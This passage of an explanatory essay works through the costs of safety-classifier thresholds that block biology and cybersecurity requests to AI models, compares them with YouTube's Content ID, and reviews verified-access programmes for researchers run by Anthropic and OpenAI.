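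| Threshold | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Lawful requests blocked | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 20 | 100 | 56% |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 91% |
| Strict | 99 | 1 | 10,000 | 99% |

The strict threshold stops four more harmful requests than the medium one and blocks 9,000 more lawful ones. If a wrongful block costs the user $1 in lost time, the strict threshold is worthwhile only if each extra harmful request it stops would have caused more than $2,250 of damage on average.

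That would be a high bar for most kinds of misuse, but it is very low for biological weapons. If an attack would cause $10 billion of damage, the strict threshold would pay for itself even if only one in 4.4 million of the harmful requests it stopped would have led to an attack. This is the best argument for accepting a system that is usually wrong when it acts. Nobody can undo an epidemic, whereas a record company can recover money from a video that Content ID missed.

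Anthropic makes a similar argument for Fable 5. Its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user biological capabilities not available elsewhere, and it thought the possible harm outweighed the frustration of legitimate users. It also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. This argument about delay justifies a broad filter at launch, but weakens the longer the filter stays in place.

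The calculation above also assumes that a wrongful block costs a dollar, which may be reasonable for a student who gets a slightly worse answer from another model. For a scientist who loses a day's work, it might be $500. At $500, about one in 8,900 of the extra harmful requests would have to lead to a $10 billion attack to justify the strict threshold. The probability might be that high, but nobody can measure it. The answer would also depend on whether the attacker could get the same help from another company's model, in which case the block would prevent little.

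Most wrong blocks fall on a small group of users. Suppose that biologists and security researchers send 1% of the million requests and receive 900 of the medium threshold's 1,000 wrong blocks. The classifier would then wrongly block 9% of their requests, but only about one in 10,000 of everyone else's. A researcher in this group who sends 20 requests a day would be wrongly blocked nearly twice a day, even though the system's overall false positive rate is 0.1%.

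They may lose valuable help. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins designed by Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, attached to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with a usual rate of 10% to 15%. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, which presented earlier results in August, Anthropic acknowledged that its most capable model was closed to life science research. The August results came from a combination of Mythos and Opus models, so the generally available Opus models may offer outside scientists some of the same benefit, but probably not all of it.

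In cybersecurity the case for very strict thresholds is weaker, because many attacks do limited and repairable damage. Defenders also need to find the same flaws as attackers, so a classifier that stops a company from testing its own software can leave those flaws open to attack.

Many of these blocks would not count as mistakes under Anthropic's definition, which treats a block as a false positive when the request falls outside the area the company meant to restrict. A virologist's request for help with a vaccine falls inside that area, so a classifier that blocks it is working as designed. A better classifier would not help the virologist unless it could also establish who was asking and why.

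### Verified access

Companies can instead vet the person making the request. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Applicants choose the level that suits their work, and those who qualify face fewer blocks than ordinary users, for whom the models stop "most cyber work".

Access for biologists has developed more slowly. Anthropic promised a programme in June, and by September it had worked with the US government to enrol the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program. They can use Mythos 5.1 for professional research and development, with its other safeguards still on. Only a set of US organisations had access to the model then, but Anthropic said it was working to include international partners.

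OpenAI's programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things. A university with a biosafety committee can easily supply evidence of these controls, but a three-person start-up may find it much harder, even if its work is just as safe.

YouTube faces a similar choice with Content ID. Restricting access limits false claims but may leave independent record labels with weaker protection. AI companies have a better reason to be strict, because they can't take back help with a weapon the way YouTube can release a false claim. Their task is also harder, because they have to predict what an applicant will do, while YouTube needs to know whether an applicant owns certain works, which documents can help prove.

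Strict admission won't be enough if companies check only the organisation. MediaMuv reached Content ID through another company's access. Similarly, even if a laboratory passed every check, one employee or one stolen password could let the wrong person use the unrestricted model. Checking individual users would reduce that risk and could also open the programmes to qualified people who don't work for a large institution.
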